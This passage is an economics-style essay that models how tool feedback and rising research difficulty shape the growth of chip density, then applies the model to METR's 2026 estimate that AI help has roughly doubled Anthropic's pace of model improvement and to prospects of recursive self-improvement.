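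Economists later made this the main reply to the feedback argument. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The calculation rests on an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

A 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues put growth in the number of transistors on a chip at a steady logarithmic rate of about 35 percent a year, a doubling every two years. Sustaining that rate took more and more researchers, so research productivity must have fallen, by an estimated 6.8 percent a year. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in the early 1970s, the 18-fold increase in research effort since then would have produced a doubling about every 40 days.

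They call the quantity density but describe it as the number of transistors on a chip. The number of transistors per unit of area grew more slowly and less evenly. If its growth is the right measure of output, research productivity may have fallen even further.

An objection from Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* is that "harder" is an odd word for this. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling then adds 32 million times as much density as a doubling did at the start, so it is no surprise that it takes more people. (The figure of 32 million is too high for density itself, which rose roughly 26,000-fold between the Burg and Ausubel plateaus of the 1970s and the 2010s, but the logic doesn't depend on it.)

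Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point about wording. They define an idea as a proportional improvement and write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is also the question that matters for the feedback argument.

A better objection is that chip companies also pay for research on lower power use, new kinds of chip and better designs. If such work took up a growing share of the total, the effort behind each doubling rose less than 18-fold. But this work would have to account for nearly all of the increase in effort to overturn the result. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine.

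Better computers may have helped engineers a great deal while their problems became harder even faster. The 18-fold figure measures only the net effect, so falling productivity doesn't prove that design tools were useless.

### A small model with feedback and rising difficulty

A simple model can separate the two effects. Let A be the level of computing and S the research effort. Better computers multiply what each engineer gets done, so effective effort is S × A^φ. Extra effort may bring diminishing returns, which the exponent λ allows for, and progress gets harder as A rises, which means dividing by A^β. The result is

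growth of A = S^λ × A^(λφ − β).

If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies growth by only 1.7, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. If φ is 0.3, computers ten times as good make each engineer twice as productive. If β is 0.5, computers ten times as good make the next 1 percent of progress 3.2 times as hard.

Growth stays constant only if the increase in research effort exactly offsets the net increase in difficulty. When S grows at a rate s, this means that λs = (β − λφ) × g, and so

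g = λs / (β − λφ),

with both rates logarithmic. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that λ is 1, β is 0.5 and research effort grows by 7 percent a year.

| Tool feedback, φ | Steady growth of computing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 17.5% | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 23% | 3 years |
| 0.3 | 35% | 2 years |
| 0.4 | 70% | 1 year |
| 0.5 | No steady rate | Keeps shrinking |

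Feedback makes growth faster in every row, but growth keeps accelerating only in the last one, where λφ has reached β. In the other rows, the line on a logarithmic chart stays straight even though the loop is operating, so a straight line is not evidence that the loop is absent.

In the last row, A drops out of the equation and growth depends on research effort alone. If effort rises exponentially, so does the growth rate. This is the double exponential of Kurzweil's second model, which therefore amounts to assuming that better tools exactly cancel the rising difficulty. If λφ is greater than β, growth accelerates even with a fixed research effort, as in the version he rejected.

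The numbers from Bloom and colleagues point to the rows above. Research effort grew by about 6.8 percent a year and computing by 35 percent, so with λ at 1, β − φ is 0.068/0.35, or about 0.19, which means difficulty has outweighed feedback. But the data give only the difference between β and φ. A φ of 0.3 with a β of 0.5 fits them about as well as a φ of 0 with a β of 0.2. In the first case, computing would have grown by 14 percent a year without the tool feedback instead of 35, while in the second the feedback contributed nothing.

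The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a temporary boost might last. Suppose φ is 0.3 and a new tool gives every engineer a one-time doubling in productivity. Growth jumps from 35 to 70 percent, but faster progress brings harder problems sooner, so half of the extra growth disappears in about six years. Growth eventually returns to 35 percent, with computing 32 times better than it would have been without the tool.

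Physical obstacles, by contrast, slow growth. If heat or the difficulty of printing smaller features raises β from 0.5 to 0.8, steady growth falls from 35 to 14 percent, even though the tools are as helpful as before. In practice, difficulty can also change suddenly, which a model with fixed constants can't capture.

### When the system does the research

At the time, nobody measured how much logic synthesis sped up the work of Intel's engineers. In AI research, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure this kind of speedup as it happens. It spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

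Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

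METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times what it was before. No comparable estimate exists for any past speed-up in chips.

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

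The share of the late-2025 acceleration due to AI is a judgement. METR thought other factors had probably influenced it, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

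There is still good reason to expect stronger feedback here than in chip design. People using synthesis and placement software still decided what to build, and research effort grew only as fast as companies hired researchers and funded their work. An AI system that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results does some of the engineers' own work.

In the model, a tool raises φ but leaves S as a count of people. A system that replaces researchers makes S itself depend on A. In the extreme case, machines do all the research and the amount they do rises in proportion to A. Then S^λ becomes A^λ, and

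growth of A = A^(λ + λφ − β).

With λ at 1, φ at 0.3 and β at 0.5, the exponent changes from −0.2 to +0.8. Growth that needed 7 percent more research effort every year to keep a steady rate would accelerate without any new staff.

Real research is unlikely to reach that extreme all at once. Amdahl's law applies to laboratories as well as to processors. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. In chip making, the slow steps include test wafers, which take weeks, and factories, which take years to build. AI research has fewer such steps, but its experiments need chips, and the supply of chips depends on those factories.

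The slow steps don't seem to have held Anthropic back much so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Some of the speed-up may also have happened before METR finished its work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

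The estimate from Bloom and colleagues doesn't show how far this can go, because A now stands for the ability of AI models rather than the number of transistors on a chip. Difficulty may rise faster or more slowly in AI research than it did in semiconductors. METR's comparison covers only about a year of faster progress, and over that time a temporary boost, a higher steady rate and a rate that keeps rising would all look much the same. Another doubling of the pace, without a matching increase in staff and computing power, would be much stronger evidence that the rate keeps rising.
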